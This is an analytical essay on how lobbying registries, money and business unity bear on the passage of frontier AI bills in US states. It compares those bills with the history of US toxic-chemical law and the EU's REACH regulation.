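
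| Last position | Organizations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | Consumer Reports |
| Opposing | 11 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Technology Association |
| Amending | About 45 | Google, Microsoft, TechNet, ACLU of Colorado |
| Monitoring | 33 | AT&T, Tesla, TikTok, Colorado AFL-CIO |

Only one of about 90 organizations supported the bill, and eleven opposed it. The governor signed it on May 17, just over five weeks after its introduction.

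The count of eleven makes the opponents look more impressive than they are. One is a lobbying firm listed as its own client. Another, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, registered a week after the governor signed the bill, perhaps to seek changes to the law later. Six of the remaining nine are chambers of commerce or similar business groups, most of them local. The other three are the Consumer Technology Association, an association of insurers and a railroad workers' union.

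About half of the organizations wanted to amend the bill, including most of the large technology companies. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' account, in which opponents who expect some law to pass switch to diluting it. Legislators adopted nine amendments between April 24 and May 8, but the registry doesn't show who asked for which amendment or whether the changes weakened the bill. Google and the ACLU of Colorado were both listed as "amending" the bill, though they probably wanted different changes.

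A second official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024), covers a House committee hearing on May 4. Seventeen witnesses spoke: one in favor, four against, eleven to ask for amendments and one as neutral. The committee then approved the bill 7–4. The registry covers the same bill in the same month, but the two records have no supporter in common. The one supporting witness represented a group that isn't in the registry, and Consumer Reports, the only supporter in the registry, didn't testify.

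SB 53 had the opposite balance, with nearly fifty supporters and eight opponents in the Senate's September 2025 briefing, and it also became law. McKay's ratio explains the two results no better than a simple count. Under that ratio, eight opponents would require 28 supporters, which SB 53 easily had, but eleven opponents would require about 39, and the Colorado bill had one. The ratio is for individual lobbyists in Washington, so this isn't a fair test of McKay's study, but it shows why nobody should apply the figure to a state's list of names.

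Lorenz's finding about varied support fits SB 53, which many kinds of groups supported, but it fits the Colorado bill only if legislators there knew about support that wasn't in the registry. That is quite possible, because officials and sponsors can back a bill without registering as lobbyists.

A list of registered positions can go out of date quickly, as the opposition to SB 1047 shows. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analyzed the bill for a hearing on June 18, after it had passed the Senate. Some of the most influential opposition came later. By early August, the Chamber's coalition of business groups could cite letters from the senior Democrat on the U.S. House science committee and from academics at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. Later that month, OpenAI opposed the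 bill in a letter arguing that AI regulation should be left to the federal government (Fortune, 2024). A count based on the June analysis would have missed the opposition of OpenAI, one of the companies the bill was meant to regulate.

The letters also show why some names on a list matter more than others. A member of Congress from the governor's party and state was probably more useful to opponents than another trade association, particularly once they turned their attention to the governor.

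OpenAI and Anthropic backed Illinois' SB 315, and TechNet objected to its audit requirement. Here too, a total of witness slips would be misleading, because it would count two of the companies the law would regulate most heavily the same as two private citizens. Their support mattered because it made it harder for TechNet to argue that frontier developers couldn't tolerate audits. For a bill like this, knowing which developers have taken a position is more useful than knowing how many slips each side has filed.

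### What a count leaves out

Registries are built from lobbyists' filings, so an organization that hires several lobbyists appears several times. Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* (2025) has 198 rows for a consumer protection bill that lost on the Senate floor, but they come from only about 75 organizations. The Colorado Springs chamber of commerce fills nine rows under two versions of its name. Counting rows would mostly measure which side had hired more lobbyists, not how many groups were on each side.

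Much of the work in any serious study is identifying each organization and its position. When Hall and colleagues merged different spellings of the same name in Massachusetts, the number of organizations fell from 4,371 to about 2,670. Even after names are merged, an organization may hold two positions at once. On SB 24-205, an outside firm registered Meta as monitoring the bill, while another lobbyist registered the company as amending it. The association of insurers was registered as both opposing and amending the bill.

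Membership of trade associations creates a related problem. Amazon, Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed the Colorado law, but none of the three registered as an opponent. A company can take a moderate position under its own name and leave outright opposition to an association it helps fund. It may also disagree with the association and have been unable to change its position. The registry looks the same in both cases, so counting all the association's members as opponents could include companies that disagreed with it, while leaving them out could miss companies that opposed the law through it.

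A count also gives every organization the same weight, however much it cares about the bill. The Colorado Sun analyzed the state's lobbying records in 2019 and found 215 clients following a bill on paid family leave. Of these, 35 supported it and nearly twice as many opposed it, while most were monitoring it or seeking amendments. The outcome in this case matched the balance of positions, as the sponsors eventually reduced the bill to a study of how such a program could work. One of them blamed pressure from lobbyists.

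The same records were less helpful for an overhaul of oil and gas regulation, which had 110 clients. One was Erin Martinez, whose husband and brother died when a gas leak destroyed their home. She paid a firm $6,000 in a month to lobby for stronger rules and had also testified at the bill's first hearing. She counts as one client in the registry, but legislators probably didn't give her position the same weight as the average company's.

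Some opposition is never recorded in a lobbying registry. The Colorado Sun found only 17 clients registered on a bill about vaccination exemptions, none of them opposed, but hundreds of mothers came to testify against it at a committee hearing that lasted until nearly four in the morning. Frontier AI bills have mostly drawn organized groups so far, but this could change if ordinary people start to care more about them. Public anger would then show up in testimony and witness slips long before it appeared in a registry.

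Lobbying disclosures can also come late. In 2019, Colorado's rules allowed up to 45 days between lobbying and its disclosure, and the speaker of the state House complained that legislators often didn't know who was lobbying on what. At the time, legislators were close to approving a three-day deadline for reports during the session. Private contact is even harder to capture. A registry may show that a company has a lobbyist working on a bill, but not that its chief executive called the governor, or what they agreed.

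The most useful information in these records may be the changes in position, which a final count omits. Verizon, the Teamsters, the teachers' union AFT Colorado and the state AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, all registered against SB 24-205 in April and dropped their opposition in the first days of May. The AFL-CIO's representative testified against the bill on the evening of May 4, and the committee adopted two amendments within about an hour. The registry shows that the federation changed its position from "opposing" to "amending" that day and to "monitoring" two days later.

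The dates suggest that the amendments, or a promise of more, satisfied the federation, but it may instead have stopped fighting because it expected to lose. Either explanation would have been good news for the bill's sponsors. A shift toward opposition is a warning, as when the Westminster Chamber of Commerce went from monitoring the bill to opposing it in late April.

California's lists are less sensitive to such changes, because a group that has won concessions loses almost nothing by staying opposed. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53's sponsor had changed the bill to address opponents' concerns, yet the state Chamber of Commerce stayed on the list of opponents.

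## Do money and business unity decide the outcome?

A list of registered positions doesn't show how much each side spent or whether the trade associations listed represent business as a whole. Political scientists disagree about how much spending or business unity matters. The evidence suggests that a well-funded campaign can meaningfully lower a contested bill's chances but usually can't decide the outcome, and that a united business community is less powerful than it looks.

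Those who think business usually gets its way point to its lobbyists, donations, and control over investment. Wilson (2001) traces the investment argument to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that democratic governments avoid policies that business dislikes because companies may respond by investing elsewhere. If he is right, business can win without lobbying. Others argue that companies often want different things, face organized opponents, and depend on politicians who have to win elections. On this view, business does best on technical questions that few other people follow.

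### The evidence that business groups get their way

The best-known evidence for the first view is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 asking whether people favored a proposed policy change, then checked whether each change happened within four years. It did for 588 of the 1,779 proposals they analyzed (33%).

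For each proposal, Gilens and Page estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they called economic elites. They also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups, taken from *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies, plus business groups that they thought the lists had missed. They combined these positions into a measure of net interest-group alignment:

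alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups strongly in favor plus half the number somewhat in favor, and O is the same figure for opponents. The logarithm (ln) gives each extra group less weight than the one before. If four groups strongly oppose a proposal and none support it, the score is −1.61. Five more strong opponents lower it only to −2.30.

Gilens and Page then estimated how closely policy followed each set of preferences, first separately and then together. Higher numbers mean a closer relationship.

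| Whose preferences | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

They concluded that economic elites and business groups have substantial independent influence on policy, while average citizens have little or none.

Most of the criticism concerns the claim about average citizens. Bashir (2015) pointed out that average citizens and elites wanted nearly the same things (their preferences had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after correcting for survey error), which makes their influence hard to separate. When Bashir simulated a world in which average citizens had slightly more than half the influence of elites, Gilens and Page's method still estimated the citizens' influence at essentially zero in over 20% of trials. In the real data, the two groups took opposite sides on 185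 proposals, and average citizens got the outcome they wanted on 47% of them. Gilens and Page responded to the simulation in a published reply.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found a different problem in Gilens's earlier work, which looked only at proposals where support among rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. Gilens combined proposals that the rich liked more with proposals that the poor liked more. Within each set, policy change became more likely as support among the poor rose. But proposals that the rich liked more were more likely to pass and tended to have less support among the poor, so combining the two sets hid this relationship, an example of Simpson's paradox.

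The result for interest groups matters more for a bill that industry opposes, and it has held up better. The estimate hardly changed when Gilens and Page added the preferences of citizens and elites. Enns reanalyzed the same data using the public as a whole and found that both public opinion and business groups' positions predicted policy change. With public opinion and other groups held at the middle of their scales, Enns's estimates imply that a proposal has about a 15% chance of adoption at the strongest business opposition in the data and about a 66% chance at the strongest business support. The equivalent change in public opinion raises the chance from about 11% to 74%.

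The selection effect that distorts counts of registered positions applies here too, so these figures don't show what would happen if business groups dropped their opposition to a given bill. Gilens and Page's combined model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so other features of a bill or its sponsors could matter a great deal.

Bashir also found that business groups and mass-based groups, such as labor unions and the National Rifle Association, had roughly equal influence per group. Business had more influence overall because there were more business groups in the data. This weakens the idea that business has a special power that other well-organized groups can't match. But it doesn't mean that SB 53's longer list of supporters should have overwhelmed its opponents, because the 43 groups in the data were among the strongest in the country and many of SB 53's supporters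 were not.

These data also cannot show how much influence the very rich have. Enns put the 90th percentile of family income at just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. The investors and executives who pay for campaigns about AI are far richer and may want quite different policies.

### Why a united business front can lose

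In *American Business and Political Power*, Smith (2000) found that on the issues that unite business, it loses in Congress unless the public is on its side. Smith used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to identify these issues, which include tax rates, air pollution and product liability. They affect many kinds of companies, and they also attract the most media coverage and organized opposition. Voters hear about them, candidates take different positions on them, and elected officials have more reason to follow public opinion.

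The issues that unite business are harder for it to win, but unity itself doesn't necessarily hurt its chances. A company wouldn't improve its odds on such an issue by persuading its allies to switch sides.

Hart (2003) quotes Smith's finding that such issues "occur only rarely" and notes that most issues concern a few firms or even one. Business may therefore lose many of its most visible fights and still get most of what it wants, because nobody else is paying attention to the other issues.

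Smith also tested Lindblom's argument, reasoning that if politicians fear losing investment, they should give business more of what it wants when the economy is weak. Smith found no sign of this. Wilson admired the book but thought it risky to reject the argument just because Smith found no statistical relationship, since it is hard to measure public opinion or to say which policies favor business. That seems right to me as a general point about method, but the absence of a large effect is still some evidence against the strongest version of Lindblom's claim.

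Frontier AI bills don't fit neatly into Smith's categories. Their main duties fall on a handful of companies, as with most narrow business issues, but state chambers of commerce and broad technology associations have opposed them, as with unifying issues. Wilson's review also covers a book that suggests one reason, Cathie Jo Martin's *Stuck in Neutral* (2000), which used hundreds of interviews with corporate government-relations executives. Martin found that small businesses often have more say than large ones in umbrella organizations, and that an organization that compromises may lose members to a rival that compromises less. A chamber of commerce may therefore oppose a bill that exempts nearly all of its members. Its opposition is weak evidence that the companies the bill would regulate are united, and some frontier developers have supported particular bills.

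Evidence from state politics also supports the idea that public attention restrains business. In *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying*, Jeff Smith (2015) compared campaign donations with letters, emails and other messages that six Missouri legislators received from constituents. Constituents' messages had a detectable effect on whether a bill passed, but donations from groups on either side did not. Smith, a former state senator, recalled that midwives, motorcyclists who wanted to ride without helmets, and people who catch fish by hand had all beaten powerful opponents without spending money on politics.

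I am cautious about the size of that effect. The model predicts that a bill with no opposing messages has an 82% chance of passing, while one with 17 has less than a 1% chance. I doubt that 17 messages can defeat a bill. Bills that provoke messages are probably already unlikely to pass for other reasons.

Gun policy challenges the idea that public attention overcomes the influence of money, because the public follows the issue closely and contributions still affect the laws. *Loaded Chambers*, a study of state gun laws from 2000 to 2024, found that contributions from gun rights groups led to looser laws where Republicans controlled the whole state government, and that contributions from gun safety groups led to tighter ones where Democrats did. Constituents' opinions had no causal effect. Money may work best when it goes to a party that already agrees with the donors. Voters' interest in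 a subject doesn't guarantee that legislators will follow their opinions, though the same pattern may not appear in AI policy, because both parties are divided over it.

### Business does best when nobody opposes it

*Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) compared how business and other groups did against different kinds of opposition on the 98 federal issues that Baumgartner and colleagues had studied. When they faced opposition, business groups were less likely than citizen groups to achieve their goals. In the relatively rare cases where nobody else opposed them or took an interest, business groups were much more likely to succeed than other groups that faced no opposition.

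Four of the researchers gave a slightly different account in Good Authority, a political science publication, writing that business and citizen groups succeeded equally often when they opposed each other. The difference may come from the period covered, since business did worse than citizen groups under President Clinton and about equally well once George W. Bush took office. The Bush administration relaxed rules on mine waste and dropped standards meant to reduce workplace injuries, as businesses had wanted. Neither account suggests that business had an advantage over citizen groups when the two were opposed.

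Business groups and citizen groups fared differently when they had no organized opponents. Business lobbyists won money for Army helicopters, which the Army needed and nobody campaigned against. Citizen groups that wanted changes to the criminal justice system also had no organized opponents, but most officials ignored them. Business can also afford to work on many small issues at once, while citizen groups have to save their money for the biggest fights.

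Frontier AI bills almost always have organized groups on both sides, so lobbying unopposed probably has less effect on whether a bill passes than on what ends up in it. A safety group with three staff members may fight hard for outside audits and have no time to contest the definition of a "reportable incident". If an industry lawyer proposes a narrower definition and nobody objects, the sponsor may accept it as a technical correction, which would weaken the bill.

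### How much one campaign can change

McKay's *Buying Policy?* (2012) used the same 1980s interviews as McKay's other work and found little direct relationship between an organization's financial resources and its success. Money correlated with certain tactics and characteristics, some of which were associated with success. Because the study compares organizations across many proposals, it doesn't show what would happen if opponents of one bill doubled their budget. The organizations may also have spent more on proposals where they expected to lose, which would make money look less useful than it was.

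In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) dealt with this problem by modeling how companies decide what to spend. Kang used all federal energy legislation from 2007 and 2008, and the energy sector's lobbying, to estimate how spending on each side affected a policy's chance of enactment. The effect was real but tiny, and Kang's summary in *Lobbying for Power* puts the average change at 0.05 percentage points, partly because each dollar had little effect and partly because competing interests canceled each other out.

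Even so, companies earned an average return of more than 130% on their lobbying. If a company would gain $5 billion from a policy and can raise the policy's chance of enactment by 0.05 percentage points for $1 million, the expected gain is $2.5 million. The spending is worthwhile even though it hardly changes the policy's prospects. By the same arithmetic, AI companies' large lobbying budgets show that a lot of money is at stake, but they would be rational even if lobbying rarely changed the result.

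Kang's average covers a whole sector's legislation, most of which had little chance of passing anyway. It also leaves out two of the main ways opponents can win, which are keeping policies off the agenda and changing the content of bills. Kang noted the first as a possibility and left the second to future research in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*.

Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode found a much larger effect for a single bill, the Waxman-Markey climate bill of 2009, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House but never came to a vote in the Senate. Meng and Rode estimated how much each company stood to gain or lose by comparing changes in its share price with changes in the odds on a prediction market, where people bet on whether such a law would pass. They then compared those amounts with what the companies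 spent on lobbying over the bill.

Lobbying lowered the climate bill's chance of enactment by 13 percentage points, according to emLab at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports a drop from 55% to 42%, while *Ashwin Rode*, from the University of Chicago's energy institute (EPIC), puts it at up to 12 points. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. This fits McKay's earlier finding that a lobbyist working against a proposal has more influence than one working for it. For both groups of companies, each additional dollar achieved less than the one before.

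I think Waxman-Markey is a better comparison for a frontier AI bill in a large state than Kang's average, because it had a real chance of passing and both sides spent a lot of money. Thirteen points is the net effect of all the lobbying, so the opponents' lobbying alone presumably had a larger effect. But a bill with a 42% chance still passes fairly often, so it wouldn't be surprising if a legislature enacted a frontier AI bill despite a similar campaign.

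The estimate depends heavily on the model, though, because nobody can observe what the bill's chances would have been without lobbying. It also comes from a single federal bill that would have affected energy use throughout the economy.

Meng and Rode also found that a sponsor could improve such a bill's chances by giving free permits to carefully chosen companies. The closest equivalent in an AI bill is probably an exemption or a higher threshold for the companies that would otherwise fight hardest. That could help a bill pass, but it would defeat the bill's purpose if the exempted companies are building the most dangerous models.

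### What the lobbying experiments tested

With experiments, researchers don't have to guess what would have happened without lobbying. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. They worked with three real lobbyists, who gave randomly chosen legislators information about pending measures. The researchers then checked whether those legislators were more likely to support the measures in public.

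In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who volunteered as an advocate briefed members of a Southern state's lower house about bills to help veterans. The outcome was whether a member cosponsored the bill. In the other three, a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association sent information about higher education funding to members of a Northeastern state's legislature, and the outcome was whether the legislators tweeted in support.

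| Experiment | Support without the lobbyist's information | Support with it |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Education funding, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Education funding, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Student aid, 2018 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. In the first experiment, a legislative staff member gave the same briefings to other legislators, whose support was 26.7%. Camp and colleagues take this as a sign that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. But the staff member happened to get more of the popular bills. After the researchers adjusted for this, the estimated effect was only 4.0 percentage points (standard error 3.1), which isn't distinguishable from zero either. The evidence for a difference between lobbyists and staff is therefore weaker than it first appears.

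The experiments are good evidence that a briefing or a one-page report won't usually persuade a typical legislator to support a bill, but weak evidence about a campaign to stop one. All the lobbyists were asking for support, and none of them offered donations or threatened to fund an opponent. In the three education experiments, the researchers also left out party leaders or other key members, in one case because the lobbyist needed to contact the leaders and couldn't leave it to chance. Those are the people who control the agenda, and Butler and Miller's results suggest that lobbying works mostly through them. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators are still writing a bill or deciding whether to take it up.

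### When a broad coalition helps

Supporters of a bill can try to offset a well-funded opponent's lobbying by recruiting allies. Wiebke Marie Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019), which studied lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in five European countries, found that diverse coalitions had no general advantage. Combining different kinds of groups helped on issues that attracted a lot of attention, but not on obscure ones.

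A likely explanation is that politicians facing a public fight want to know how different parts of society will react, and an alliance of unlikely partners reassures them. On a technical issue that gets little public attention, they may care more about expertise, and a varied coalition has to spend time agreeing on what it wants. Lorenz's finding that committees prefer bills with varied support is consistent with this explanation, although Lorenz studied Congress and didn't separate issues by how much attention they received.

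For a frontier AI bill, this suggests that unions and children's charities are most useful once the bill is in the news, and may be less useful in a negotiation over how to measure training compute. A broad coalition can also help the opponents. When academics and startup founders joined trade associations in opposing SB 1047, supporters had a harder time dismissing the opposition as a few large companies protecting their profits.

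### What AI companies spend

In 2024, the year of SB 1047, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying, up from $260,000 the year before. Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. These totals cover everything the companies lobbied on in Washington, so they don't show how much either spent on state bills, or on which side.

Much larger sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that wants light national rules instead of separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. That is over 50 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2024. The committee's backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

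Leading the Future named as its first target Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in the state Assembly and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The race is weak evidence about the industry's power over legislation. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, six months before the primary, so the vote could not affect whether it became law. Bores's position on AI was also only one of many reasons to vote for or against him.

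Such spending could also work even if its target wins the election. A legislator in another state who sees millions of dollars spent against a bill's sponsor may decide not to introduce a similar bill, or may remove its liability provisions before anyone asks. The spending could also backfire by making the sponsor better known and attracting donations from people who dislike the industry. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare what legislators did after August 2025, including how many sponsored frontier AI bills and which duties those bills contained, with what similar legislators did before.

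## When did chemical safety laws pass over industry opposition?

Chemical makers have fought safety laws for more than fifty years, long enough to see how the fights ended and whether the laws worked. Frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to judge whether they work. In both industries, a few large companies know much more about their products than regulators do, and legislators have to act on incomplete evidence. But most of the chemical laws passed after people had been hurt, while frontier AI bills mostly concern catastrophes that haven't happened.

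### The 1976 law and its five years of failed bills

In February 1971, President Richard Nixon asked Congress to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict dangerous chemicals before they did widespread damage. Congress took more than five years to agree, according to *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*, a history in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law.

Supporters had majorities almost from the start. Both chambers passed a version in 1972 and again in 1973, but they couldn't agree on how EPA should screen new chemicals. The Senate wanted manufacturers to submit test results on nearly every new chemical at least 90 days before production. The House wanted to require this only for chemicals that EPA had listed in advance as likely to be dangerous. An EPA official later said it was close to impossible to predict what companies would invent. The House passed its 1972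 bill in the last week of the session, which ended before the chambers could agree. In 1973, a committee of members from both chambers began trying to merge the two bills, but it was still deadlocked more than a year later, with House members under heavy pressure from industry lobbyists.

The companies disagreed about whether to accept a new law. Dow Chemical opposed any new law, and its president, Earle Barnes, wrote a letter planning a campaign by employees, relatives, suppliers and customers. He wanted to defeat the bills or get enough votes against them to sustain a veto, and considered weakening them through House amendments "a last resort". The two most active trade associations accepted that some law was needed and asked for a selective one. Rohm and Haas, another manufacturer, supported one of the stricter Senate bills. At the time, it was in litigation over the deaths of 20 to 25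 employees, allegedly from lung cancer caused by a chemical it used.

Much of the argument was about cost. Dow estimated that the Senate bill would cost industry $2 billion a year. The Manufacturing Chemists Association estimated $358 million to $1.3 billion, and EPA estimated $79 million to $142 million. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reviewed all three studies and said they would "feel least uncomfortable" with $100 million to $200 million. Dow's estimate was at least ten times as high. The auditors also pointed out that nobody had estimated the benefits.

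Several things had changed by 1976, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The press was reporting one contamination scandal after another. In EPA's *Quarles Testifies on the Need for Toxic Substances Act*, the agency's deputy head told Congress that vinyl chloride, used to make plastics, had killed at least 15 Americans by causing a rare liver cancer. CBS arranged a special screening of a documentary about chemicals and cancer for members of Congress. Labor unions, which had done little on the issue before 1975, started a serious campaign. It was also an election year, and manufacturers expected a Democrat to win the presidency, so they saw little prospect of a more lenient bill later.

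President Gerald Ford's administration first supported screening all new chemicals, then reversed itself in November 1975. A week before the reversal became public, industry representatives met senior White House budget staff. Ford then overruled the administration's top environmental advisers at a meeting they weren't invited to. Yet he signed the bill on October 11, 1976, less than a month before the election and on the last day he could sign it before it died. Advocates of change rarely win when an administration defends existing policy, but Ford wanted a weaker law rather than no law.

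Supporters made major concessions to pass the bill. *In Anticipation* (1976) reported that summer that Representative Bob Eckhardt, the House sponsor, had agreed to an industry-supported substitute to ease the bill through committee. The substitute covered only chemicals that "significantly" contributed to a risk, added cost to the factors EPA had to weigh before requiring tests, and exempted small businesses from most record-keeping. Negotiators from the two chambers later restored some of the Senate's wording. The final act required companies to notify EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but it didn't require them to prove that the chemical was safe.

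The largest concession let the tens of thousands of chemicals already in use stay on the market without safety testing. Rothschild (2023) describes in *Unreasonable Risk* how the act put the burden of proof on EPA. To restrict an existing chemical, the agency had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk", a term the act didn't define, and then choose the "least burdensome" remedy.

An environmental lawyer, J. G. Speth, warned Congress that an agency with wide discretion but no firm duty to act would produce "some regulation of toxic substances but not much". This prediction was roughly right. By 2016, EPA had required tests on just over 200 existing chemicals and banned five, according to EcoWatch's *Battle Lines Are Drawn as Congress Reforms the 40-Year-Old Toxic Substances Control* (2016).

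### How opponents beat the asbestos ban

EPA chose asbestos as its test case because the evidence of harm was strong. It announced in 1979 that it was considering a rule. President Ronald Reagan's first appointees stopped that work and spent 1981 to 1983 seeking a voluntary agreement with the asbestos industry. In 1984, EPA sent two proposed rules to the White House budget office, which held them up after the industry lobbied against them. Work resumed almost two years later, after Congress had investigated the delay. EPA issued a ban on nearly all uses of asbestos in 1989.

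Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. It ruled that EPA had failed to compare the ban with less burdensome options or to put a value on many of the health benefits. In a follow-up ruling, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1991), the Fifth Circuit left the ban in place only for products that nobody was making or importing when EPA issued it. For the next quarter century, EPA didn't try to ban another existing chemical under the same section of the law.

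Rothschild uses internal EPA records to dispute the common conclusion that the law was hopeless if EPA couldn't use it to ban asbestos. EPA officials left out risks to the general public, assumed that protective equipment would keep workers safe, and refused to put a dollar value on the deaths the ban would prevent. Rothschild argues that with standard methods, the benefits would have exceeded the costs.

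This is persuasive about asbestos, but the statute was still partly at fault. EPA needed such a thorough analysis only because the 1976 act made the agency justify each restriction, and every step in that process gave opponents another chance to block the restriction. A frontier AI law that let developers release any model unless the state proved it unreasonably dangerous would have the same weakness.

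### Why manufacturers came to want a federal law

Reformers spent years trying to get Republican support for a stronger law, but they made progress only after states began to act on their own. By the 2010s, Rothschild reports, states had more than 1,100 laws on chemical harms, including bans on some flame retardants and on chemicals used in plastics. Manufacturers can't easily make a different product for each state, so the strictest rule often became the national one. After Maine banned the chemical BPA from some children's products, for example, the toymaker Hasbro removed it from everything it sold.

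The American Chemistry Council's *2016 Amendments to TSCA*, the industry's own account, describes falling public confidence in EPA, a "patchwork" of state laws, and pressure from buyers to drop certain chemicals. The industry had defended a weak federal law because that law suited it. Once states began regulating chemicals themselves, leaving the federal law unchanged meant accepting more state bans.

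Democrats and the chemical industry each had something the other wanted. Democrats wanted EPA to judge risk on health and environmental evidence alone, because they blamed cost-benefit analysis for the loss of the asbestos ban. The industry wanted federal law to preempt state rules, and an early draft it backed would have blocked new ones as soon as EPA started studying a high-priority chemical. Senator Barbara Boxer of California called the bill "worse than the existing statute", and the attorneys general of eight states opposed it.

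The final version let states keep more of their powers. The table combines Rothschild's account with a summary in the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound's *New law will increase testing of chemicals*.

| Situation | What a state may do |
|---|---|
| The state's rule was in place before April 22, 2016 | Keep it |
| EPA hasn't taken up the chemical | Restrict or ban it |
| EPA has named the chemical for study | Pass a rule within about a year and a half, or wait for EPA |
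| EPA misses its deadline | Act on its own |
| EPA finds no unreasonable risk from a use | Nothing new on that use |
| EPA restricts the chemical | Nothing new, unless EPA grants an exemption |

The House passed the bill on May 24, 2016, and the Senate followed on June 7, according to ECOS (2016), an association of state environmental agencies. Boxer voted for it after the changes and told the Senate that it was "better than current law" (Congressional Record, 2016). The bill removed the "least burdensome" test and required EPA to decide whether each new chemical was safe before it reached the market. In 2024, EPA used its new powers to ban the only type of asbestos still in use in the United States.

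Rothschild thinks Democrats nevertheless made a bad trade. Risk evaluations involve many of the same judgments that went wrong in the asbestos case, such as whose exposure to count. Under the first Trump administration, EPA left out exposures that other laws covered, which made chemicals look safer. When EPA finds that a use of a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, states also can't restrict that use, so a lenient EPA can now weaken protection nationwide. Exchanging state AI laws for a federal standard would carry the same risk.

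The trade had some merit, though, because without preemption Congress would probably have left the 1976 act in place, and most states would have regulated very few chemicals. Whether it was a good trade overall depends on how often EPA uses its powers, which changes with each administration.

### The industry's attempt to reopen the law

By 2025, manufacturers were trying to change the law again, mainly because EPA's reviews of new chemicals were slow. Company fees pay for about a quarter of that program, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026), and the authority to collect them was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026) explains that renewing the fees gave Congress an opportunity to amend the rest of the law.

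*Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026) compares the two resulting drafts, one from a House subcommittee in January and one from a Senate committee in February. The House draft was broader. It would have had EPA consider a use that companies didn't intend only if it was known or "more likely than not" to happen (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026). The Senate draft focused on speeding up reviews of new chemicals. At a March hearing, senators from both parties largely agreed that the Senate draft needed more work, according to E&E News' *Enthusiasm lacking for Senate Republican TSCA offering*. In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law.

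Neither draft had become law by mid-November. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought Congress might still renew the fees before the end of the year but probably wouldn't make larger changes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which makes the industry's task harder. Even though Republicans controlled Congress and the White House throughout 2026, chemical companies couldn't quickly undo the parts of the 2016 law they disliked, which is a good example of the status quo advantage working against business.

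### REACH and the burden of proof

In December 2006, the European Union adopted a regulation called REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data in order to sell it, even if the chemical was already on the market. Companies must also apply for permission to keep using substances on a list of the most dangerous. REACH therefore put the burden of proof on companies, whereas in the United States regulators needed evidence to take a chemical off the market.

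The European Commission set out the plan in 2001, and the industry responded with forecasts of severe economic damage. A study for Germany's main industry federation projected that, in the worst of three scenarios, the country would lose 6.4% of its economic output and 2.35 million jobs. The lost output would have been worth well over €100 billion a year. The Commission estimated that the plan would cost the whole EU a total of €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion over 11 to 15 years.

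The forecasts reached the leaders of Britain, France and Germany, who wrote to the Commission's president in September 2003 to warn that the plan could damage European industry. The US government also lobbied against the plan. Environmental groups tried to make the issue personal. The conservation group WWF tested blood from volunteers, many of them members of the European Parliament, and found industrial chemicals in every sample.

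The Commission weakened the plan before formally proposing it in October 2003. It exempted polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics, and asked for less information on chemicals made in small amounts. These changes cut its estimate of the direct costs from more than €12 billion to €2.3 billion. Governments and Parliament later further reduced the testing required for low-volume chemicals.

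The last big dispute was over whether companies should have to replace the most dangerous chemicals whenever a safer alternative was available, as Parliament wanted. Under the final compromise, a company can keep using many of these chemicals if it shows that it can control the risk, but it has to study the alternatives and submit a plan for switching if a suitable one exists. Parliament approved the deal by 529 votes to 98.

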